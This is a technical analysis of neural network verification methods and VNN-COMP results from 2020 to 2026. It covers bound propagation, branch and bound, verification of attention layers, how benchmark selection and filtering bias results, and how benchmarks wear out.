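On NN4Sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but made verification take 80% longer. The number of verified properties hardly changed, rising from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and staying the same on the other two benchmarks. Clipping made a bigger difference on problems outside the competition. For a stability property of a simulated quadrotor's controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping reached no verdict in three days. With complete clipping, it finished in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems.

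The gains are modest on larger image classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, β-CROWN verified 59.5% of the images, BICCOS 60.5%, and BICCOS with clipping 65.5%. Attacks failed on 84.0% of the images, so for 18.5% neither an attack nor the full set of techniques could determine whether the network is robust.

### What attention layers add

Everything so far works because a ReLU network becomes linear once each neuron's state is known. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do not become linear in this way because of their attention layers. For each position in the input, such as a word or a patch of an image, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of positions. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses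 these weights to average the values.

The first difficulty is the multiplication. An ordinary layer multiplies unknown numbers by fixed weights, but queries and keys both depend on the input. If $p$ lies between $l_p$ and $u_p$, and $q$ between $l_q$ and $u_q$, their product has the linear bounds

$$l_p\,q + l_q\,p - l_p l_q \;\le\; pq \;\le\; u_p\,q + l_q\,p - u_p l_q$$

These bounds are correct but can be loose. If both numbers lie between −1 and 1, the bounds at $p = q = 0$ are −1 and 1, while the true product is 0. A score sums many such products, so the errors add up.

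Softmax brings further curves, because it raises a constant to the power of each score and then divides by the sum of the results:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

An exponential curve bends upwards, so a line joining its ends lies above it and a tangent lies below it. The division needs separate bounds. Multiplying the weights by the values then gives another product of two unknowns.

GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that extends branch and bound to such functions, splits the range of a value at some point $s$, with one case for $z \le s$ and another for $z \ge s$. For a ReLU, $s$ is 0. For other functions, the verifier has to choose it. The gap between the two bounds on a product shows what a split achieves:

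$$(u_p - l_p)(q - l_q)$$

Halving the range of $p$ halves the gap, but no number of splits removes it. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear, but splitting a product or a softmax only brings it closer to linear, so a verifier isn't guaranteed to finish after a fixed number of cases.

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on a small image-classifying transformer with about 76,000 parameters. Clipping cut the average time from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds and the average number of subproblems from 150 to 85, but raised the share of verified images only from 59% to 61%. No attack had succeeded on any of the images, so the remaining 39% were unresolved.

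### Zonotopes, star sets and conflict-driven search

CORA and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, represent the possible values in each layer as a zonotope. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1. Layers without activation functions transform it exactly. At each unstable ReLU, as Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, explain, the method adds one new direction to cover the approximation error. In the two-neuron example, the output becomes

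$$y = 1 + \epsilon_1 + 0.5\,\epsilon_3 + 0.5\,\epsilon_4$$

where $\epsilon_1$ stands for $x_1$, and $\epsilon_3$ and $\epsilon_4$ come from the two unstable neurons. The output therefore lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches CROWN's, and the lower one is worse than the 0 that optimised slopes give. Both verifiers then go on to split inputs or neurons, so they too use branch and bound.

nnenum and NNV use star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow linear constraints on the $\epsilon$ values. This lets a star set describe one side of a split exactly. An exact analysis of the example produces four sets, one for each combination of neuron states, and finds the true output range of 0 to 2. The price is that finding the limits of a star set usually means solving linear programs. Both verifiers therefore start with coarser approximations and turn to the exact method only when these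 fail. NNV can also compute the complete set of counterexamples, which is useful to an engineer but earns no extra points.

NeuralSAT uses the search method of SAT solvers, programs that look for solutions to true-or-false formulas. It treats each neuron's state as a true-or-false choice and uses bounds to check whether a partial set of choices still allows a counterexample. If it doesn't, the verifier identifies the choices responsible and records a rule against repeating that combination, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. BICCOS uses the same idea but records linear inequalities instead of logical rules.

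### How far the competition caused the convergence

In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools "seem to converge" on linear bound propagation on GPUs within a branch-and-bound framework. The 2026 entries support this, with some qualifications. PyRAT switched from a machine without a GPU in 2025 to one with a GPU in 2026. Vibecheck, a newcomer that finished second, combines slope optimisation and GPU branch and bound with zonotopes, star sets and integer programming, according to Ladner and colleagues. Bright, another newcomer, finished seventh using the same family of bounds as α,β-CROWN. NNV, however, finished fifth with star sets. It also ran on a GPU machine but uses the GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees, so judging by hardware alone would overstate the convergence.

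Researchers had described branch and bound for neural networks and CROWN by 2018, two years before the first edition, so the competition did not create the shared method. The oval20 results also give developers a strong reason to adopt GPU bound propagation whether or not they compete. The competition probably helped the method spread faster, because every team could see each year how far ahead the winner was on shared problems and hardware of similar cost. Its time limits, often under two minutes, also favour methods that produce usable bounds quickly.

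Shared software also helped spread the method. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal 2026 entrant, computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, an open-source library from the α,β-CROWN team. It uses only CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting, and still finished ninth of thirteen. The developers of nnenum, whose core method is star sets, have added bounds similar to CROWN's over the past few years. These changes fit the view that the competition spread the method, but nobody can observe what the same teams would have done without the competition.

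It is harder to judge whether the competition also narrowed research. The approach most likely to have been neglected is semidefinite programming, which can capture connections between neurons more tightly than straight lines do. None of the thirteen entrants in 2026 listed it among their methods, but there is a good technical reason for that. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with SDP-FO, a leading verifier of this kind, on seven networks. SDP-FO took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN took less than a minute on average. β-CROWN still proved robustness for more images on all seven networks, so longer time limits would not have reversed the result.

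The competition more plausibly narrowed the range of problems than the range of methods. Its old file format ruled out global robustness, for example, which requires stable classifications across the whole input space, not just around chosen inputs. Athavale and colleagues report that the best earlier verifier for a version limited to confident classifications could handle only 15 ReLU neurons. Their own verifier, TwoSafe, handles networks with up to 500 by using zonotopes that track two runs and the difference between them. PyRAT's developers likewise credit its zonotopes with letting it handle the new 2026 properties that relate several inputs or networks.

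## What the results from 2020 to 2026 show about progress

α,β-CROWN has won every edition of VNN-COMP since rankings began in 2021, but winning scores don't measure progress. The number of instances each verifier solved is a better guide, provided that the comparison is between like and like.

### The record by year

The editions since 2024 are the easiest to compare because all three used the same two tracks, types of machine and points for each verdict, while earlier editions followed different rules. The 2024 figures below come from *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from the reports on the next two editions. The counts of solved instances are for the regular track.

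| Year | Verifiers | Benchmarks (regular + extended) | Regular instances | Solved by the winner | Solved by the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 12 + 9 | 2,387 | α,β-CROWN: 2,285 (95.7%) | PyRAT: 1,760 (73.7%) |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 + 9 | 2,699 | α,β-CROWN: 2,575 (95.4%) | NeuralSAT: 2,437 (90.3%) |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 + 6 | 3,373 | α,β-CROWN: 3,164 (93.8%) | Vibecheck: 3,108 (92.1%) |

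Read as a trend, the table suggests that the best verifier got slightly worse while the second best improved enormously. Neither conclusion is safe.

The runner-up's figure for 2024 is low partly because of a formatting error. NeuralSAT wrote its counterexamples in a slightly different format from the one the rules required, so the scoring program counted them as wrong, and NeuralSAT finished last with 0 points. With the problem fixed, Brix and colleagues ranked it second, with 1113.1 points out of 1200, ahead of PyRAT's 1000.8. The fix must have involved more than cancelling penalties, because a score above 1100 requires points on all twelve benchmarks and the original results list NeuralSAT on only eight.

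The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved a smaller percentage of instances overall because the benchmarks changed. Eight joined the regular track in 2026, seven of them from the previous year's extended track, and they were harder than the rest. α,β-CROWN solved 549 of their 664 instances, or 83%. On the sixteen benchmarks already in the regular track, the share it solved rose from 95.4% to 96.5%.

Benchmarks can also change while keeping their names. CIFAR-100 had four networks in 2022 but only two of them when it returned in 2024, because its proposers wanted to reduce its complexity. A higher share of solved instances after 2022 could therefore reflect the choice of networks. ReluSplitter, which rewrites networks to make them harder to verify, shrank from 220 instances in 2025 to 120 in 2026, and the share of instances that α,β-CROWN solved rose from 78% to 100%.

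In 2026, the organisers also began to require that a counterexample's input satisfy the property's conditions exactly, as Ladner and colleagues explain. A verifier could gain or lose correct verdicts under the new rule even if it had not changed.

### Twelve benchmarks that returned every year

A fairer comparison uses only the twelve benchmarks in the 2024 regular track. All of them returned in 2025 and 2026 with the same number of instances, 2,387 in total, although cGAN, a small benchmark of image-generating networks, came back in a revised version. These are the numbers solved by the verifiers that took part in all three years, along with Vibecheck:

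| Verifier | Machine | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,285 | 2,263 | 2,294 |
| Vibecheck | GPU | – | – | 2,283 |
| PyRAT | CPU, then GPU in 2026 | 1,760 | 1,886 | 2,118 |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 489 (format error) | 2,139 | 2,031 |
| NNV | CPU, then GPU from 2025 | 736 | 1,027 | 1,712 |
| CORA | GPU | 828 (format error) | 1,646 | 1,526 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,398 | 1,415 | 1,257 |

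The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved only nine more instances in 2026 than in 2024, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. Several of its rivals improved a great deal, and Vibecheck, a newcomer written with an AI coding agent, came within eleven instances of it. The main progress on these benchmarks since 2024 has been that more teams perform at about the level α,β-CROWN had already reached.

The top result stayed flat partly because few instances were left to solve. The 1,080 safeNLP instances make up 45% of the total, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them every year. Nearly all the unsolved instances are in three image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CORA. α,β-CROWN solved 481 of their 580 instances in 2024, 457 in 2025 and 489 in 2026.

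Even these numbers don't measure progress cleanly, because the organisers draw new instances each year for most benchmarks. In safeNLP, for example, the number of false properties went from 659 to 647 to 662. The effect is larger on harder benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 149 of 200 instances in 2024, 129 in 2025 and 160 in 2026. The 2025 draw was probably harder than the other two, since α,β-CROWN is unlikely to have got much worse that year and then much better, especially as its developers had added clipping in 2025. PyRAT's results also fell and then rose, from 92 to 86 to 119. NeuralSAT's proofs, which the format error didn't affect, went from 89 to 87 to 104.

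Chance alone can produce differences of this kind. If a verifier solves about three quarters of such instances on average, the standard deviation of the difference between two random draws of 200 is about 4 percentage points. α,β-CROWN rose 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 between 2024 and 2026, which could easily be due to chance.

### ACAS Xu, where the instances stay the same

The ACAS Xu benchmark avoids this problem because it has the same 186 instances and 116-second time limit in all three years. In 2024 only α,β-CROWN solved every instance. In 2025 α,β-CROWN, nnenum and NeuralSAT did. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT did, while nnenum and NeuralSAT each missed three. Weaker verifiers made larger gains. NNV, for example, solved 97 instances in 2024, 110 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. Because several verifiers now solve every instance, further progress among the best verifiers can only be measured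 by their solving times.

The published times are misleading. In 2024 they included the time a verifier needs to start, and the 2025 figures appear to do the same. The 2026 figures must exclude it, because α,β-CROWN has times of a third of a second there although it takes 5.6 seconds to start. The table gives the times in seconds for the first ACAS Xu instance, as published and with the measured start-up time removed from the 2024 and 2025 figures:

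| Verifier | Published: 2024 / 2025 / 2026 | Without start-up: 2024 / 2025 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 9.9 / 8.5 / 2.4 | 2.9 / 2.5 / 2.4 |
| PyRAT | 7.9 / 13.2 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 7.2 / 2.1 |
| NeuralSAT | 4.6 / 18.1 / 11.3 | 4.3 / 12.2 / 11.3 |
| CORA | 12.1 / 15.9 / 7.2 | 2.2 / 5.0 / 7.2 |
| nnenum | 1.5 / 1.4 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 0.5 / 1.0 |

α,β-CROWN became four times faster according to the published times, but the improvement is only about 17% when start-up time is excluded. CORA and nnenum have slowed down since 2024 by the same measure, although their published times fell. These figures come from a single easy instance, but the results are similar on the third instance, where α,β-CROWN took 2.2, 1.9 and 1.8 seconds.

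Progress on ACAS Xu is clear over a longer period. In 2017, Reluplex needed just under eight hours to prove property 3, which concerns an intruder directly ahead, for the 42 networks on which it holds. In the 2024 results, nnenum's times for the same networks add up to 51 seconds, of which about 38 were spent starting the program 42 times. Excluding startup, nnenum took about 13 seconds, roughly 2,000 times less than Reluplex.

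Some of that improvement comes from hardware, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 processor cores. But even if nnenum had used all 64 perfectly and Reluplex only one, the extra cores would explain only a factor of 64. That would leave a factor of more than 30, and faster cores since 2017 are unlikely to explain all of it without better algorithms. nnenum's machine had no GPU. α,β-CROWN, which used one, needed about 57 seconds for the same 42 proofs after start-up.

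### Better algorithms, better hardware or wider support

The machines on offer did not change between 2024 and 2026, so a verifier could get better hardware only by switching to another type. The best example is PyRAT, which ran on the same type of CPU machine in 2024 and 2025 and moved to a GPU machine in 2026. It solved 126 more of the 2,387 instances in 2025 than in 2024, which new hardware can't explain, and another 232 in 2026. More than half of those 232 were in NN4Sys, where it went from 40 solved instances to 163. On one of the slower ACAS Xu instances, its time without start-up fell from 48 seconds in 2024 to 2 seconds in 2026. PyRAT's developers also changed the program, so the results don't show how much of the speedup or the 2026 gain came from the GPU.

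NNV improved even more, and the GPU probably contributed little, since NNV uses it only for its probabilistic method. Its biggest gain came in 2026, a year after it moved to a GPU machine, when it solved 899 safeNLP instances, up from 348. Of the 551 additional instances, 469 were counterexamples and only 82 were proofs, so NNV improved much more at finding violations than at proving that none exist. The total number of solved instances doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who wants a guarantee.

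Verifiers have also progressed by supporting more kinds of networks. Seven benchmarks from the 2024 extended track returned in 2025 and 2026 with the same number of instances, 449 in total. They include ViT, ml4acopf (whose networks contain trigonometric functions) and YOLO (object detection). An average of just over two verifiers solved at least one instance of each benchmark in 2024, compared with five in 2026, but much of this increase came from the larger number of entrants. The average share of entrants that solved at least one instance rose from 29% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, then fell to 38% in 2026.

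α,β-CROWN solved 314 of these 449 instances in 2024, 355 in 2025 and 356 in 2026. The entire net gain in the first year came from ViT, where the number of proofs rose from 84 to 125 out of 200. That is a rise of about 20 percentage points, far more than random draws would normally produce, on the same type of machine. PyRAT, which had no results on ViT in 2024, proved 83 properties in 2025, and NeuralSAT went from 11 to 67. This is the clearest sign in the recent results that the limits of verification moved, and not just the average tool. The improvement then stopped. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

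### Could NeuralSAT serve as a control?

If a verifier did not change from one year to the next, any change in its results would have to come from the instances, the machines or the rules, and the other verifiers' results could be corrected for those changes. NeuralSAT looks like a candidate, because Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. list the same commit for it in 2025 and 2026. A commit is a saved version of a program's source code, and its identifier is computed from the contents, so the same identifier means the same code.

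However, the commit identifier may have been left over from the previous year's text, since the reports reproduce the teams' own descriptions. CORA's entry lists the same commit in 2024 and 2025, even though the links lead to different repositories and the 2025 description adds a new way of narrowing down the inputs. A repeated commit is therefore weak evidence that a tool did not change.

NeuralSAT's results are mixed evidence on whether the program changed between the two years. Its times without start-up were similar, at 12.2 and 11.3 seconds on the first ACAS Xu instance and 12.4 and 11.5 on the third, as one would expect from the same program on the same type of machine. But its start-up time fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds, it missed three ACAS Xu counterexamples that it had found the year before, and it proved six properties in Cersyve instead of four. Randomness in the search for counterexamples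 could explain the three misses. The other two differences are harder to explain if nothing changed.

The largest difference, on safeNLP, could have arisen even if the program hadn't changed. NeuralSAT had 1,070 correct verdicts and no wrong ones there in 2025, but 963 correct and 86 wrong in 2026. The wrong verdicts and the 573 valid counterexamples add up to 659, three fewer than the number of false properties. Most of the wrong verdicts were therefore probably on false properties for which NeuralSAT's counterexamples failed the new, stricter check.

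If NeuralSAT really was unchanged, we could use its results to correct roughly for differences in difficulty between the two years' instances. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet together, it solved 265 of 400 instances in 2025 and 273 in 2026, a gain of 8. α,β-CROWN went from 304 to 337, a gain of 33. The difference of 25 instances, or about 6 percentage points, would be an estimate of α,β-CROWN's real improvement. But NeuralSAT gained 25 instances on CIFAR-100 and lost 17 on TinyImageNet, so the correction depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

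The organisers could get a much better control by rerunning last year's winner on the new instances, or by keeping some instances fixed. In 2024, Brix and colleagues suggested benchmarks for tracking progress, but such benchmarks were still only an idea in 2026. For now, anyone measuring progress has to reconstruct it from results produced for another purpose.

### Whether one verifier dominates

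In 2026 α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The 209 instances it left unsolved were concentrated in a few places:

| Benchmark | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 77 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 200 |
| CORA | 28 | 180 |
| TinyImageNet | 23 | 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 22 | 60 |
| All others | 19 | 2,533 |

No instance can have both a proof and a counterexample, so a verifier with more of either than α,β-CROWN on a benchmark must have solved at least one instance that α,β-CROWN did not. Excluding cases where the other verifier also returned wrong verdicts on the benchmark, this happened only twice. Vibecheck found one more counterexample on TinyImageNet, and ACT had its 200 unconfirmed "unsat" verdicts on ViT. Comparing totals gives only a minimum, because two verifiers with equal totals may have solved different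 instances. Still, the totals offer little evidence that adding a second verifier to α,β-CROWN would have helped much within the competition's time limits.

A lower-ranked verifier can be faster. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2024, nnenum took 5.4 seconds on a CPU, while α,β-CROWN took 21.6 seconds on a GPU machine, including 7 seconds to start. The other six verifiers gave no answer within 116 seconds. An engineer with thousands of small networks to check might reasonably prefer nnenum, although it ranked far below α,β-CROWN.

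Research outside the competition also suggests that verifiers have complementary strengths. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared CPU and GPU verifiers on local robustness properties of 79 networks. They used the tools as an ordinary user would, whereas competition teams adapt theirs to known benchmarks. They found that most verifiers supported only ReLU networks and that none was best on all instances. They concluded that running a portfolio of several verifiers would be more efficient than relying on one. This is consistent with the competition results, since a verifier can have the highest total and still be slower or less successful than a rival on many instances. The advantage of a portfolio may be smaller now, because the study predates the latest tools.

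Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the competition's organisers, ran a larger test of α,β-CROWN alone on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. He used 10,000 test images for each classifier and allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image, several times the competition's usual limit. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts, or 5%. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks.

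Leaving even a few per cent of images unresolved can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Two of the networks classify the same kind of images and were tested with the same size of change allowed to each image. The verifier proved that the first network was correct and robust on 66.0% of the images, and the second, which is wider, on 60.3%. But it timed out on 6.6% of the images for the first network and 14.3% for the second. If all of those images were robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network would be ahead. The best verifier available therefore could not establish which network is more robust, even with more than a quarter of an hour for each image.

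## How benchmarks are chosen, filtered and worn out

α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65.4 points in 2026, and 38.9 of those points came from a single benchmark, Traffic Signs Recognition. It has only 45 instances, based on three photographs for each of three networks, and α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there to Vibecheck's 22. In 2025 this benchmark was in the extended track. If the entrants had left it there, the gap at the top of the main ranking would have been 26.5 points. More than half of the winning margin therefore depended on a vote that took place before the final runs.

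### Who proposes the benchmarks

The benchmark descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce show where the 24 regular benchmarks of 2026 came from:

| Proposer | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN team | 7 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, YOLO, LSNC, SoundnessBench, NN4Sys (with Northeastern University) |
| Stony Brook University, home of nnenum and Vibecheck | 3 | cGAN, LinearizeNN, VGGNet16 |
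| Other 2026 entrants | 3 | CORA, ReluSplitter, Challenging Certified Training |
| Developers of verifiers that did not enter in 2026 | 3 | ACAS Xu, Dist Shift, TLL Verify Bench |
| Others | 7 | Cersyve, Collins RUL CNN, MetaRoom, ml4acopf, safeNLP, SAT ReLU, Traffic Signs Recognition |
| Not named | 1 | MalBeWare |

Teams with a verifier in the contest proposed 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, a slightly larger share than its four of the 16 that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025. Its share rose because the entrants promoted ViT, YOLO and LSNC from the extended track.

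Benchmark selection may be biased. Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, warned that problems chosen by a technique's developers may not represent any broad or important class of problems. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, blame the competition's reliance on verifier developers for a lack of diversity and difficulty. This can happen without bad faith, because developers propose the problems they work on, and their verifier is usually good at those. LSNC, for example, grew out of the α,β-CROWN team's research on neural controllers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80 of its instances, while the next best verifier solved nine.

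There is also a good case for the present arrangement. Someone has to train the networks, write the properties in the right format and supply a program that generates new instances, and few people outside the field volunteer. The networks are public before the final run, so rivals can prepare for them. Proposing a benchmark also doesn't guarantee a good result on it. CORA came eighth on the CORA benchmark, and NeuralSAT, whose team includes Nguyen, solved 108 of the 120 ReluSplitter instances, while two rivals solved all of them.

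The 2026 scores give some support to both sides. These are the average scores of the top five verifiers, out of 100 per benchmark:

| Verifier | Seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team | Other 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 54.4 | 84.3 |
| NeuralSAT | 50.4 | 80.7 |
| NNV | 20.5 | 59.2 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on every benchmark that its team did not propose, so it does not owe its victory to the ones that it did. Vibecheck even did marginally better on those seven, although only because of ACT's unconfirmed verdicts on ViT. Without them, both would average about 97. But PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV all did much worse on the seven than on the rest. Perhaps these benchmarks suit α,β-CROWN's methods, or perhaps they are simply harder, and the scores can't separate the two explanations. Dropping all seven would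 leave the top four in the same order, but CORA would overtake NNV for fifth place and n2v would overtake Bright for seventh.

The entrants' votes are a partial check on proposers, but voters have interests too. A team gains from any benchmark on which it expects to beat its nearest rivals, and it has little reason to support one that its verifier can't read. Some teams evidently vote on other grounds. Traffic Signs Recognition needed votes from at least half of the entrants, but only three verifiers solved anything on it, so several teams must have supported a benchmark on which they then scored nothing.

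### What filtering does to the results

Proposers also decide which instances to keep. For ViT, the α,β-CROWN team started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. They ran a 100-step attack from each of 1,000 random starting points per image and discarded the images on which it succeeded. They also discarded images for which a simple method similar to CROWN could easily prove robustness. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each of two networks.

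Suppose that a network classifies 1,000 images correctly, that an attack breaks 300 of them, and that simple bounds prove another 500 robust. The filter leaves 200. The shares that three imaginary verifiers solve then look very different before and after filtering:

| Verifier | Hard images solved | All 1,000 images | Filtered 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and simple bounds only | 0 | 80% | 0% |
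| Strong verifier | 120 | 92% | 60% |
| Improved version of it | 140 | 94% | 70% |

If $h$ is the fraction of images that survive the filter and $s$ is the share of those that a verifier solves, its share of all the images is

$$1 - h(1 - s)$$

assuming that it also solves everything the filter removed. With $h = 0.2$, a gain of ten percentage points on the benchmark is worth two on the full set. Filtering is therefore useful for comparing strong verifiers, because it spends no machine time on images that all of them can handle. It also makes the solved share useless as an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images. α,β-CROWN's 61.5% on ViT is the share it solved of what two other methods had left over.

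The choice of filter also matters, because discarding whatever CROWN can prove lowers the score of any verifier that relies on CROWN alone, while a different method of equal strength might still verify some of the remaining images. CIFAR-100 was filtered this way, and the effect shows in the results of SuperSimple, the minimal entrant that uses only an attack and CROWN-style bounds. It found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other verifier, but proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so the time limit, rather than loose bounds, may explain some of its failures.

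Unlike the ViT filter, the CIFAR-100 filter deliberately keeps some images that an attack can break, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that report false properties as proved. A program that answered "unsat" on every CIFAR-100 instance in 2026 would have earned 1,670 points for the 167 instances without a known counterexample and lost 4,950 on the other 33. On ViT, where the filter left no known counterexamples, it would have lost no points. The α,β-CROWN team acknowledges that ViT may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. Keeping a few dozen breakable images in ViT would have made ACT's 200 "unsat" verdicts much easier to judge.

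### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark wears out when nearly every verifier solves nearly all of it. Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple, a basic program, partly to detect this. He reasoned that a benchmark SuperSimple can solve can't measure progress among the best verifiers. In 2026, SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%.

That figure depends heavily on safeNLP, which supplied 823 of the 1,551. On the other 23 benchmarks together, SuperSimple solved 32%. It came close to exhausting these four:

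| Benchmark | Solved by SuperSimple | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 149 | 150 | 150 |
| CORA | 147 | 152 | 180 |
| Dist Shift | 61 | 72 | 72 |
| safeNLP | 823 | 1,080 | 1,080 |

On MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved more instances than Vibecheck or PyRAT. On safeNLP it found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs. Across the whole regular track, it found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A standard attack is enough to find most counterexamples on these benchmarks, and verifiers still differ mainly on instances where the property is true.

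SuperSimple doesn't detect every worn benchmark. It solved only 15 of the 60 LinearizeNN instances, but nine other verifiers solved all 60. LinearizeNN's networks have just four inputs, so a verifier that splits the input ranges can finish quickly, while one that never splits leaves many instances unsolved. The benchmark still separates basic verifiers from complete ones, but its results can't be used to rank the leaders. Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved every instance on ten of the 24 benchmarks.

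Voting does little to retire such benchmarks. All twelve from the 2024 regular track were still there in 2026. Lower-ranked teams have a reason to keep them, because a perfect result earns 100 points no matter how many other teams achieve it. For example, nnenum got 200 of its 489.3 points from perfect results on LinearizeNN and Collins RUL CNN, which at least six other verifiers matched on each benchmark.

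### Rewriting networks to make them harder

Li and Nguyen's program ReluSplitter makes an old instance harder without changing its answer. It replaces stable neurons, which need no splitting, with unstable ones that together compute the same values.

Their example has two inputs, with $x_1$ between 1 and 4 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. One neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$. What it receives always lies between 3 and 7, so it is always active. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and builds two neurons that switch on and off there:

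$$a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3.5), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2 + 3.5)$$

A third neuron in a new layer then recombines them:

$$m = \text{ReLU}(a - b + 4.5)$$

If $x_1 + x_2$ is more than 3.5, $b$ is 0 and the third neuron receives $x_1 + x_2 - 3.5 + 4.5$, which is the original $x_1 + x_2 + 1$. If it is less than 3.5, $a$ is 0 and the result is the same. The new network therefore gives the same output as the old one on every input, and any property true of one is true of the other. For a neuron that receives $z$, the general recipe uses an offset $\tau$ inside the range of $z$, a positive scale $s_+$ and a negative scale $s_-$:

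$$a = \text{ReLU}(s_+(z - \tau)), \quad b = \text{ReLU}(s_-(z - \tau)), \quad m = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{a}{s_+} + \frac{b}{s_-} + \tau\right)$$

The example network had two unstable neurons and now has four, which raises the number of combinations from 4 to 16. Half of the 16 are spurious, since $a$ and $b$ can't both be positive and are both zero only at a single value of $x_1 + x_2$. A verifier that treats the two neurons separately doesn't account for this. Its bounds also get looser. CROWN handled the original neuron exactly, but its upper line for $a$ is up to 0.94 too high. A verifier that detected the pattern could merge the pair again, so the added difficulty is somewhat artificial.

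Li and Nguyen tested this on instances that every verifier under comparison could already solve within one or two minutes. They also built control networks of the same size with no added unstable neurons, to check that any slowdown did not just come from the extra layer. The table shows how many times as long the rewritten instances took as the originals:

| Networks | Verifier | Average | Median |
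|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| MNIST_FC (handwritten digits) | α,β-CROWN | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| MNIST_FC (handwritten digits) | NeuralSAT | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| Oval21 (small photographs) | α,β-CROWN | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Oval21 (small photographs) | NeuralSAT | 9.83 | 2.63 |

The control networks for these six pairs took at most 13% longer on average. A typical instance got only slightly harder, except on Oval21, but a minority got much harder. The difficulty of ACAS Xu hardly changed for α,β-CROWN, probably because that verifier could split the five inputs instead. Of the 55 rewritten instances that timed out on two sets of image classifiers, only seven were solved when Li and Nguyen raised the time limit to 20 minutes.

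The competition's version mixes original and rewritten networks and gives verifiers three times as long for the rewritten ones. By 2026 it already no longer separated the leaders, because α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120 instances. SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples, as expected, since an attack depends only on the function a network computes, and the rewriting doesn't change that function.

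ReluSplitter also preserves the answer of the instance it rewrites, so if nobody knows whether the original property holds, the answer for the rewritten one is unknown too. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) presents a way to build new instances that are provably robust by construction, with separate controls for several sources of difficulty, whereas ReluSplitter adjusts only the stability of neurons.

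### Sampling by measured difficulty

Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark takes a different approach and looks for hard instances that occur naturally. It reuses his test of six image classifiers, in which α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties. Kaulen sorted the properties of each network by how long α,β-CROWN had taken, then drew ten at random:

| Time α,β-CROWN needed | Properties drawn per network | Total |
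|---|---|---|
| up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| no answer in 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts make up 5% of the full set but 30% of the benchmark, so, as with ViT, the solved share is much lower than it would be on ordinary images. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 competition instances (63%), compared with 95% of the full set. Here, though, the full set's timeout rate is public, so readers can see how far the sample departs from it. The benchmark also keeps some easy instances, which lets weaker verifiers show improvement.

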